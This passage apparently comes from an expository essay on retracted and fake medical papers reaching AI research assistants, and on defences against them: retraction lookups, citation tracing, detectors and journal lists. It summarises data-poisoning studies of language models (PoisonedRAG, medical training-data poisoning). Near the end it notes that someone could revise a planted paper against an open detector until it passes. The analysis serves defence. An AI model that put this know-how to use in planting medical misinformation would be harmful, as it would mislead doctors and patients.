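The format of a planted paper may make it more likely to mislead a model. Mahmud Omar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, told reporters that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like professional medical writing than when it looks like a social media post. Paper-mill articles also look like professional medical writing, which is one reason to think models would treat planted papers similarly.

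Accidental cases are a poorer guide to how a model handles conflicting sources. Few people have published evidence against an obscure microRNA finding, and hardly anything in print contradicted bixonimania before the disclosure. If a planted paper falsely claimed that a common blood-pressure drug causes strokes, the model would also retrieve large trials and guidelines that contradict it. It might then follow the majority, report a controversy or favour the newest paper. Accidental cases rarely show which it would do, because researchers have seldom recorded what else the system retrieved.

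Xu and colleagues' recalculated meta-analyses are a rough parallel. One retracted trial among several usually didn't decide the outcome. But a meta-analysis weights trials by a formula, while a language model has no such rule and could give a striking abstract more influence than its sample size deserves.

The stakes also depend on what readers would do if they believed the claim. According to the first bixonimania preprint, most patients lose their symptoms after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. An assistant that repeated this would have been recommending a product, although none of the accounts mentions one doing so. To Vima reports that Osmanovic Thunström thinks someone could exploit the same weakness commercially. She also warned in the Scientific American interview that others might use it maliciously, but gave no example of anyone who had.

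### How long a false paper lasts

Accidental contamination supports the fifth premise most strongly. Retracted trials had typically stood for almost two years before their retraction, and copies not marked as retracted remain in text collections long afterwards.

Bixonimania stayed in the literature about as long. The server withdrew the second preprint, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), after 23 months, and only once *Nature* had exposed it. The stated reason was "fabricated and non-authentic content", although the fabrication had been disclosed in the preprint's text from the start. The *Cureus* article was retracted after 16 months. Text copies of the second preprint survive without the withdrawal notice, and copies of the *Cureus* article survive with the sentence about bixonimania and no mention of the retraction.

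Some readers may have noticed the joke and never reported it. Osmanovic Thunström guesses that reviewers stopped other manuscripts that cited the disease, which would leave no public record. A withdrawal date shows when the server acted, but someone may have seen through the hoax much earlier.

It is unclear whether a deliberately planted paper would last longer in the literature than a paper mill's. Investigators catch many mill papers because mills reuse templates and images, so exposing one paper leads to dozens of others. A single planted paper might not share templates or images with any other. But if it made a false claim about a common treatment, it would attract specialists who could see that the claim conflicts with their own results. Most mill papers escape this scrutiny because hardly anyone reads them.

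Someone who plants a false paper may also need less time. A researcher who buys authorship wants the paper to stand for as long as their career depends on it, but someone trying to mislead patients during an outbreak might need only a few weeks. Journals almost never retract a paper that fast, so the correction times in accidental cases are more than long enough.

### Comparison with laboratory poisoning

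Security researchers have tested deliberate poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per target question to databases of millions of texts, and the systems gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90 per cent of the time. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard tests. Both teams wrote their texts to change a system's output, whereas paper mills write theirs to advance someone's career. Both teams also put the texts straight into the data, which assumes that publication and indexing would succeed. Accidental cases give strong evidence about those two steps. But multiplying their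 publication rate by the 90 per cent from *PoisonedRAG* would not show how often planted papers would succeed, because no single text in either case had to both get past an editor and rank highly in a search. An editor may accept a text that ranks poorly, or reject one that reads strangely because it was tuned to rank highly.

### Do accidents understate or overstate the risk?

Accidental contamination may understate the risk from planted papers. If papers that weren't written for AI systems still end up in their answers, papers written to be retrieved and repeated should do so more often. The laboratory results support this view, and so does bixonimania, which reached several assistants after very little work.

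Accidental contamination could instead overstate the risk, because the evidence comes largely from topics where false papers face little competition. Paper mills favour obscure molecules, on which there are few sound papers to outrank the fakes. The stem-cell questions almost named their targets. Bixonimania was the only possible answer to questions about its own name, but it came last when a user asked about symptoms that real diseases also cause. This evidence doesn't show that a planted paper could change an assistant's advice on a well-studied topic, such as aspirin after a heart attack.

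*PoisonedRAG* weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. Its attacks succeeded even against systems that searched millions of texts, but the researchers knew each question in advance and planted several texts for each one, and the questions tested general knowledge. Someone planting false medical papers would have to anticipate how thousands of doctors and patients word a question, and would also face many guidelines and reviews that repeat the accepted answer.

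Both readings can be right, but for different questions. When the subject is a little-studied molecule, a rare disease or a new product with two or three papers behind it, accidental contamination is good evidence of exposure, and a deliberate attempt would probably have more effect than the accidents have had. When a general practitioner asks whether a Mediterranean diet prevents strokes, a planted trial would have to displace or contradict decades of research, and accidental cases provide very little evidence about whether it could. More people ask the second kind of question, but someone selling a product may care only about the first.

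## What would keep these papers out of medical answers?

The easiest defence is to check whether each paper has been retracted. A good check can catch most retracted papers, but it misses false findings repeated in reviews and fake papers that no journal has withdrawn. The defences against those are slower and flag more sound work by mistake.

### Checking retraction status

A developer can check papers against the Retraction Watch database, Crossref's records and PubMed. When building the index, the software would:

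1. Find each document's DOI and PubMed number, or match its title, authors and year if it has neither.
2. Group the preprint, deposited manuscript and published version of the same study, so that one retraction marks every copy.
3. Look up the identifiers in all three sources, and record whether each entry is a retracted article, an expression of concern, a correction or a retraction notice.
4. Attach the result to every passage cut from the document.

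When the assistant drafts an answer, the software would then:

1. Take the identifiers from the draft's references, including papers from live web search, and confirm that each one belongs to the title beside it.
2. Look them all up again.
3. If a retracted paper supports a claim, have the model write the answer again without that paper.

The second lookup catches papers that journals have retracted since the last update and papers that were never in the index. The title check is needed because models sometimes pair a real title with another paper's number, as Topaz and colleagues found. Deleting only the reference from the finished answer would leave the claim in place with nothing to connect it to the retracted paper.

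Developers should use all three sources because each has gaps. According to Crossref's technical documentation page *Retraction Watch*, publishers never reported many of the retractions in the Retraction Watch database. Staff gather them from publishers' websites and update the data every working day. The database covers expressions of concern and corrections less fully, so developers should also look for PubMed's labels.

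Gaps occur in the other direction too. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes an article that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still showed no warning at the end of March. The user who wrote the post suspected that this was because Zotero checks only Retraction Watch's data. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive. He told MIT Technology Review that accurate records have to be compiled by hand and that a complete database would take more resources than anyone has.

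#### Stale copies

A developer who downloads the retraction list once will miss every later retraction. At the 2025 rate of a little over 5,000 retractions a year, a list refreshed annually would be missing about 2,500 on average, or roughly 4 per cent of the approximately 66,000 in the database. A list refreshed monthly would be missing about 200. These averages don't show that retractions can come in batches. If a journal retracts several hundred papers on wound care the day after an annual refresh, answers to nurses' questions could draw on them for a year.

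Every 12 hours, Covidence, a program for writing systematic reviews, updates its alerts about retractions, expressions of concern and journals it classes as problematic. A medical AI assistant could check as often, since the Retraction Watch data are free to download.

A tool that stores an old copy of a paper can miss its later retraction. The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a New York cancer hospital, tested three research tools on a laboratory study of tamoxifen and breast cancer that the journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, SciSpace supplied what looked like the original PDF, with no watermark or notice. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." PubMed and the publisher both clearly labelled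 the article as retracted. The librarians think SciSpace had stored an early copy and never updated it. Looking up the DOI would have caught the retraction even without a new PDF.

Uploaded files need the same lookup. Tay gave several assistants a PDF of a retracted paper, first without any mark and then with "RETRACTED" printed across the pages. When he asked for a summary, they gave one without a warning in both cases, and the stamp often made no difference unless he asked directly about retraction. He recommends that software extract the DOI from any uploaded PDF, look it up and warn the user even if the file has no retraction mark.

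#### Remove or label?

Some products remove retracted papers from their search results. Tay reports that Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant do this. Removing the papers is safer for questions about treatment, because the model can't rely on a passage it never receives.

Removal has two drawbacks. If a patient brings a printout of a retracted trial to an appointment, an assistant with no record of the trial can't tell the doctor what happened to it. Removal also hides errors in the retraction data. A reader who sees a false label can follow the link and find the mistake, but nobody will notice that a sound article is missing from an index. In a thread on Crossref's community forum, a user asks whether 18 Elsevier articles were marked as retracted by mistake. In an older thread, *Retracted Items*, Zotero's staff describe removing a warning from an article because the record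 behind it was a correction, not a retraction.

EBSCO, which sells library databases, argues for labeling retracted papers partly because they are useful to people tracing the history of an idea. Labels can also explain why a paper was retracted. Clarivate says its Web of Science platform shows Retraction Watch's reasons for a retraction beside the record, so a reader can tell plagiarism from invented data.

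But a label in the search results may not appear in the answer. In Tay's tests, Scite and the Primo Research Assistant retrieved records correctly marked as retracted, then summarised the papers without passing on the warning. Undermind gave a warning about one retracted paper but not another. Tay traced the difference to the metadata Undermind received, in which only the first paper had "RETRACTED" in its title. This fits Gracia's finding that larger models use correction labels when they have them.

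Tay's proposal combines the two approaches. By default, the system leaves retracted papers out of its search. If a user wants them, for example for historical work, ordinary code adds the word "retracted" to each citation, so the warning appears even if the model doesn't mention the retraction. The model also receives the retraction notice. For medical assistants, I would add an exception to the default so that when a user names a paper, the system always looks for it and reports its status. For a paper like the 2013 PREDIMED report, the software should also follow PubMed's link to the corrected version.

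### What the companies do

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) provides the most useful comparison of companies' claims with their products' behaviour. In June 2025 the magazine's journalists asked four research tools questions based on the 21 retracted papers in Gu's imaging study, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction.

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, of 21 | What the company said |
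|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | Has since added retraction data from several sources |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | Does not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Perplexity | 11 | Does not claim to be 100 per cent accurate |
| Elicit | 5 | Removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted |

Consensus co-founder Christian Salem said that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". The company now combines data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In an August test on the same papers, Consensus cited five of them.

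A fall from 18 to 5 is too large to be chance, even for a tool whose answers vary as much as Consensus's do. It is good evidence that better retraction data help, although five of the 21 papers still got through. The retest used the same 21 papers, however, so a fix for those papers alone would have looked as successful as a general one. The article also gives no results for sound papers, which would have shown whether Consensus had begun to cite fewer papers of every kind.

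The independent test by Labenbacher and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. They used the July 2025 version of Consensus and collected answers from June to September, so some of the answers may predate the change.

**Elicit.** The company told MIT Technology Review that it was "still working on aggregating sources of retractions". Elicit's help page says that it searches over 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, and that its main search tools add papers every week, but it gives no schedule for rechecking papers already in the collection. A retracted paper that entered through Semantic Scholar or PubMed might therefore remain there, though the magazine didn't report which five papers Elicit cited or why. Relying on OpenAlex alone could also remove most retraction notices, because OpenAlex wrongly marks them as retracted.

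Elicit did better than SciSpace on the tamoxifen paper, but its summary still dropped the retraction label, a problem Tay also found elsewhere. Elicit linked to a PDF stamped as retracted on every page, and its plain-text copy contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout.

SciSpace failed on the tamoxifen paper and had the worst result in Labenbacher and colleagues' overviews. Tay found, however, that SciSpace showed one little-known retracted paper only after he filtered by year and journal. He speculates that some tools rank retracted papers lower, but that a well-known paper with many citations can overcome the penalty. If he is right, the penalty fails on the retracted papers that people are most likely to encounter.

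Labenbacher and colleagues' results can't show whether OpenEvidence removes retracted papers or just favours recent guidelines. One way to find out would be to ask it about topics on which the only studies are recent and retracted, since a preference for newer work wouldn't exclude them.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on 2026 versions, so the companies may do more now to keep these papers out. One published assessment of Elicit, SciSpace and Consensus can't serve as evidence either way, because *The Canadian Journal of Information and Library Science* retracted it in 2026.

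### Tracing reviews and guidelines back to retracted trials

A check of a guideline's own retraction status will miss a retracted trial that the guideline relies on. To catch this, software would have to look up every reference in each review or guideline in the index and record any that a journal has retracted.

In summer 2025, LibKey, a service that connects library catalogues to articles, began flagging articles that cite at least one retracted paper, according to MSK Library. The University of Stirling uses LibKey to warn readers in its library search. A developer could run the same check on an assistant's index.

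A citation alone doesn't show whether a review or guideline relied on a retracted trial. A review may cite the trial to explain why it was left out, and a guideline may cite it in the introduction without using the result. Flagging every citation would penalise careful reviewers. It would be better to check whether the retracted trial is among the studies the review pooled. Reviews usually list these in a table, so a language model could probably extract them, with a person checking the ones that matter most.

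Checking references one step back may not be enough. In the letrozole example, the fertility guideline cited a review that had pooled the retracted trial. Software that checked only the guideline's own references could miss the problem. It would have to check the review's references too, and it would lose some references at each step. Topaz's audit of invented references had to leave out the 23 per cent that had no PubMed number. If each of two steps independently kept 77 per cent of references, the software could follow about 59 per cent of two-step chains.

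When the software finds a retracted trial among those pooled in a review, removing the whole review would usually be an overreaction, since about four in five of the affected meta-analyses in the VITALITY project kept the same direction and statistical significance without the retracted trials. It would be more useful to recalculate the result without the trial, or at least to tell the doctor how many of the pooled trials have been retracted. A doctor can act on a warning such as "One of the four trials behind this recommendation has been retracted."

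### Screening papers that no journal has retracted

Undetected fakes have no record to look up, so software has to assess the paper itself. The Problematic Paper Screener, developed by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and his colleagues, searches the literature for a list of odd phrases, such as "bosom peril" in place of "breast cancer". People who copy a text sometimes run it through paraphrasing software to avoid plagiarism checks, and the software replaces standard terms with these strange synonyms. Volunteers examine the papers the screener finds.

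This method wrongly flags relatively few papers, because hardly any honest author writes "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". Readers can also easily check why a paper was flagged. But the method finds only papers that contain phrases on its list. A mill that writes its own text or uses a modern chatbot will rarely produce these phrases, so a paper that passes may still be fake.

#### Pub-Guard-LLM

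Pub-Guard-LLM is meant to assess any biomedical paper. Chen and colleagues built it from 12,192 PubMed articles published between 2000 and 2025, each with a title, an abstract and information about its authors and journal. They trained it on 10,000 of these and tested it on 500 others, along with about 1,200 papers on four cancers that they had kept out of training.

Chen and colleagues also gave Pub-Guard-LLM reputation ratings for authors, institutions and journals. They based an author's rating on the h-index, which measures how much others cite a researcher's papers. An institution's rating came from its average citations, and a journal's came from its rank by impact factor. A larger language model, which was given each training paper's retraction status, then wrote an explanation for that status. If the paper had been retracted, the larger model was instructed to make "a firm case" for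 retraction. Pub-Guard-LLM learned to produce both the verdict and the explanation.

They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are retracted, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of retracted papers that the model flags. Pub-Guard-LLM scored 68.6 per cent on the general test set and averaged 76.2 per cent over all five sets. The best competing classifier averaged 66.9 per cent. Four language models not trained for the task, three of them built for medicine or scientific literature, scored only 17 to 49 per cent. Simply asking an assistant's own model to spot bad papers may therefore not work.

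These scores come from sets in which 22 to 39 per cent of the papers were retracted, hundreds of times the rate in the literature. An F1 score doesn't give the false-alarm rate, but if precision and recall were both 68.6 per cent on the general test set, the model would have wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the unretracted papers. If 3 per cent of the literature were fake, only about 19 per cent of the papers it flagged would actually be fake.

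Another problem is that Chen and colleagues label every unretracted paper as sound, but some are probably fakes that nobody has caught. The model was therefore trained to pass some fakes, and some of its "false alarms" may be correct. The labels also don't distinguish fraud from honest error.

A fluent explanation doesn't make a verdict more trustworthy. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the models' explanations for relevance and coherence, and ranked OpenScholar's highest and Pub-Guard-LLM's second. But OpenScholar had the worst detection score, 16.9 per cent, and got most of the retractions wrong. Three doctors found Pub-Guard-LLM's explanations reliable, though three are too few to establish much. Chen and colleagues say Pub-Guard-LLM should support human review and never reject a manuscript automatically.

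#### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when most papers are genuine. Take a million papers, 3 per cent of them fake, and a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity:

- Of the 30,000 fakes, it flags 27,000 and misses 3,000.
- Of the 970,000 genuine papers, it wrongly flags 48,500.
- It flags 75,500 papers in total, of which 36 per cent are fake.

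A publisher that made an accusation every time the detector flagged a paper would be wrong almost two-thirds of the time. The same detector would be more useful for a search index. Removing every flagged paper would cut the share of fakes from 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, though it would also remove 5 per cent of the genuine papers. The chance that ten independently retrieved papers include a fake would fall from 26 per cent to about 3 per cent.

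The balance changes with the topic, as this table shows for the same detector.

| Papers on the topic that are fake | Flags that are right | Fakes left after removing flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 22% | 84% | 2.9% |

A flag on a gastric-cancer paper could therefore deserve far more weight than one on a paper about fatigue after chemotherapy. A developer could use the detector only on badly affected topics, or rank flagged papers lower instead of removing them.

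False alarms almost certainly fall unevenly on genuine papers, although the calculation assumes otherwise. If the detector has learned to recognise formulaic English, most of the 48,500 lost papers could come from a few countries or kinds of hospital. Losing 5 per cent of the trials on blood pressure would hardly matter, but losing half of the genuine papers on a disease found mainly in one region could leave a doctor there with no relevant evidence.

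### Journal lists and study quality

A developer can instead restrict the search to approved journals. Consensus has a Medical Mode that searches only a set of over 1,000 "top medical journals", according to TMC Library's *AI Research is Here! Try Consensus!*. Elicit offers filters for journal quality and study type. With a list of approved journals, the developer doesn't have to judge individual papers, and the search excludes most predatory journals along with preprints, blog posts and course pages.

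It is much weaker against paper mills, which have also reached highly cited journals. In Chen and colleagues' data, 22 to 39 per cent of the retracted papers in each set counted as "high profile", meaning their authors, institutions or journals ranked highly.

The main objection to lists is that they penalise sound work from small journals and poorer countries. A hospital in a region with many venomous snakes may publish its snakebite results in a national journal that few foreigners cite. A doctor treating a bite needs that study more than one in a famous American journal. Because existing lists disagree, whether a study is included could also depend on which list a company bought.

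Detectors that use reputation can have the same fault. Chen and colleagues grouped papers with similar wording and compared the model's verdicts on those from high- and low-ranked sources. They found signs of bias against papers from low-ranked journals in 46.1 per cent of 2,192 samples, and none against those from high-ranked journals. These disparities don't prove any verdict wrong, because low-ranked journals may publish more bad papers. But removing the reputation ratings lowered the model's average F1 score from 76.2 to 66.5 per cent, about the level of the best competing classifier, so its advantage seems to come from the ratings.

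The researchers tried to reduce the bias, and the best compromise was a debate in which one model argues for the paper, another argues against it and a third decides. This cut detected cases of bias by about 30 per cent and lowered the F1 score only to 73.5 per cent. Cases of bias against low-ranked journals fell from 1,011 to 481, but those against little-cited authors rose from 166 to 198 and those against little-cited institutions from 282 to 348.

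Weighting papers by the quality of the study is fairer than excluding journals. The retriever's score for each passage could be multiplied by a weight for the study's design:

ranking score = similarity × quality weight

Suppose a search system multiplied each paper's similarity score by a weight for its study type, with 1 for randomised trials and 0.5 for studies in cells. A cell study with a similarity of 0.85 would score 0.43 and rank below a trial with a similarity of 0.70, but it could still come first if no trial existed. This should help in medicine, because so many suspected paper-mill articles are laboratory studies, and answers about treatment should rest on trials anyway. A good trial in a small journal would also keep its full weight.

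But a paper's description of its methods can be false, so an invented trial with 2,000 participants would outrank a real one with 80. Checking a public trial registry would expose some invented trials, though a registration shows only that someone filed a plan.

### Scoring an assistant on retracted papers

Developers need a way to tell whether any of this works. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score for each answer:

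R = 1 − (retracted citations used as support without a warning) / (citations that support a claim)

Suppose an assistant recommends a drug and cites ten papers in support. One has been retracted, and the assistant doesn't mention it. The score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the assistant had said the paper was retracted and shouldn't be relied on, the score would be 1. Citations that support no claim don't count in the denominator, so a system can't raise its score by adding irrelevant references.

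Chauhan's formula sets the denominator to 1 when an answer has no supporting citations, which gives the answer a perfect score of 1. A medical assistant that repeats a retracted finding from its training data without citing anything would therefore score higher than one that cites its sources but makes one mistake. The score also doesn't account for findings that reach an answer through a review and, like Labenbacher and colleagues' scoring, gives every unflagged citation the same weight.

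A bigger problem is that a high average score can hide a group of unreliable answers. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed might score about 0.998, simply because retracted papers are rare. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 answers with ten supporting citations each, and 20 of the 10,000 citations are to retracted papers without a warning. The average is 0.998. If those 20 citations are split evenly among the test's ten answers to nurses' questions about dressings for leg ulcers, each of those answers relies on two retracted papers and scores 0.8, while the other 990 score 1.

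Developers should therefore report the score by topic, along with the share of answers that contain at least one unflagged retracted paper. They should also write many of the test questions on badly affected topics. Chauhan similarly argues that the score becomes informative on contested questions and those prone to fraud. The score is still a proposal, and no one has published a result for any assistant.

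### Which defences would stop a planted paper?

A status check can't catch a planted paper that nobody has retracted, no matter how many databases it uses or how often it runs. For 16 months, it would have passed the *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania. It limits the damage only after someone has exposed the fake and the journal has acted. Tracing references has the same limit because it relies on the same records.

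The odd-phrase method would catch people who plant false claims only if they were careless. A detector like Pub-Guard-LLM might catch more, since an invented author has no citation record and Chen and colleagues found that missing information tends to indicate a weaker paper. But someone planting a claim could add a real researcher's name or buy a place for the claim in a respectable journal. Anyone can also run an open detector on a draft and revise it until it passes.

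Journal lists offer the most protection against someone with little money or patience. A strict list would have kept out both bixonimania blog posts and both preprints, which took almost no effort to publish. To get past the list, that person would need to have an article accepted or find an honest author willing to cite the fake. Weighting papers by study design could make matters worse if the software relies on a paper's own description of its design. The second bixonimania preprint described a randomised trial, so it would have received the highest weight.

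A system that required agreement between independent research groups before recommending a treatment would be harder to fool. Someone planting fake papers would have to invent several groups and get all of their papers indexed. The rule would also withhold genuine new findings until someone repeated them, which might never happen for rare diseases. An assistant could still report such a finding to the doctor with a note that only one group had published it.

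Oransky and other experts suggest giving models more of the criticism that papers receive, such as journals' peer reviews and comments on PubPeer. This could expose a planted paper long before a retraction, but only if a specialist had read the paper and objected publicly.
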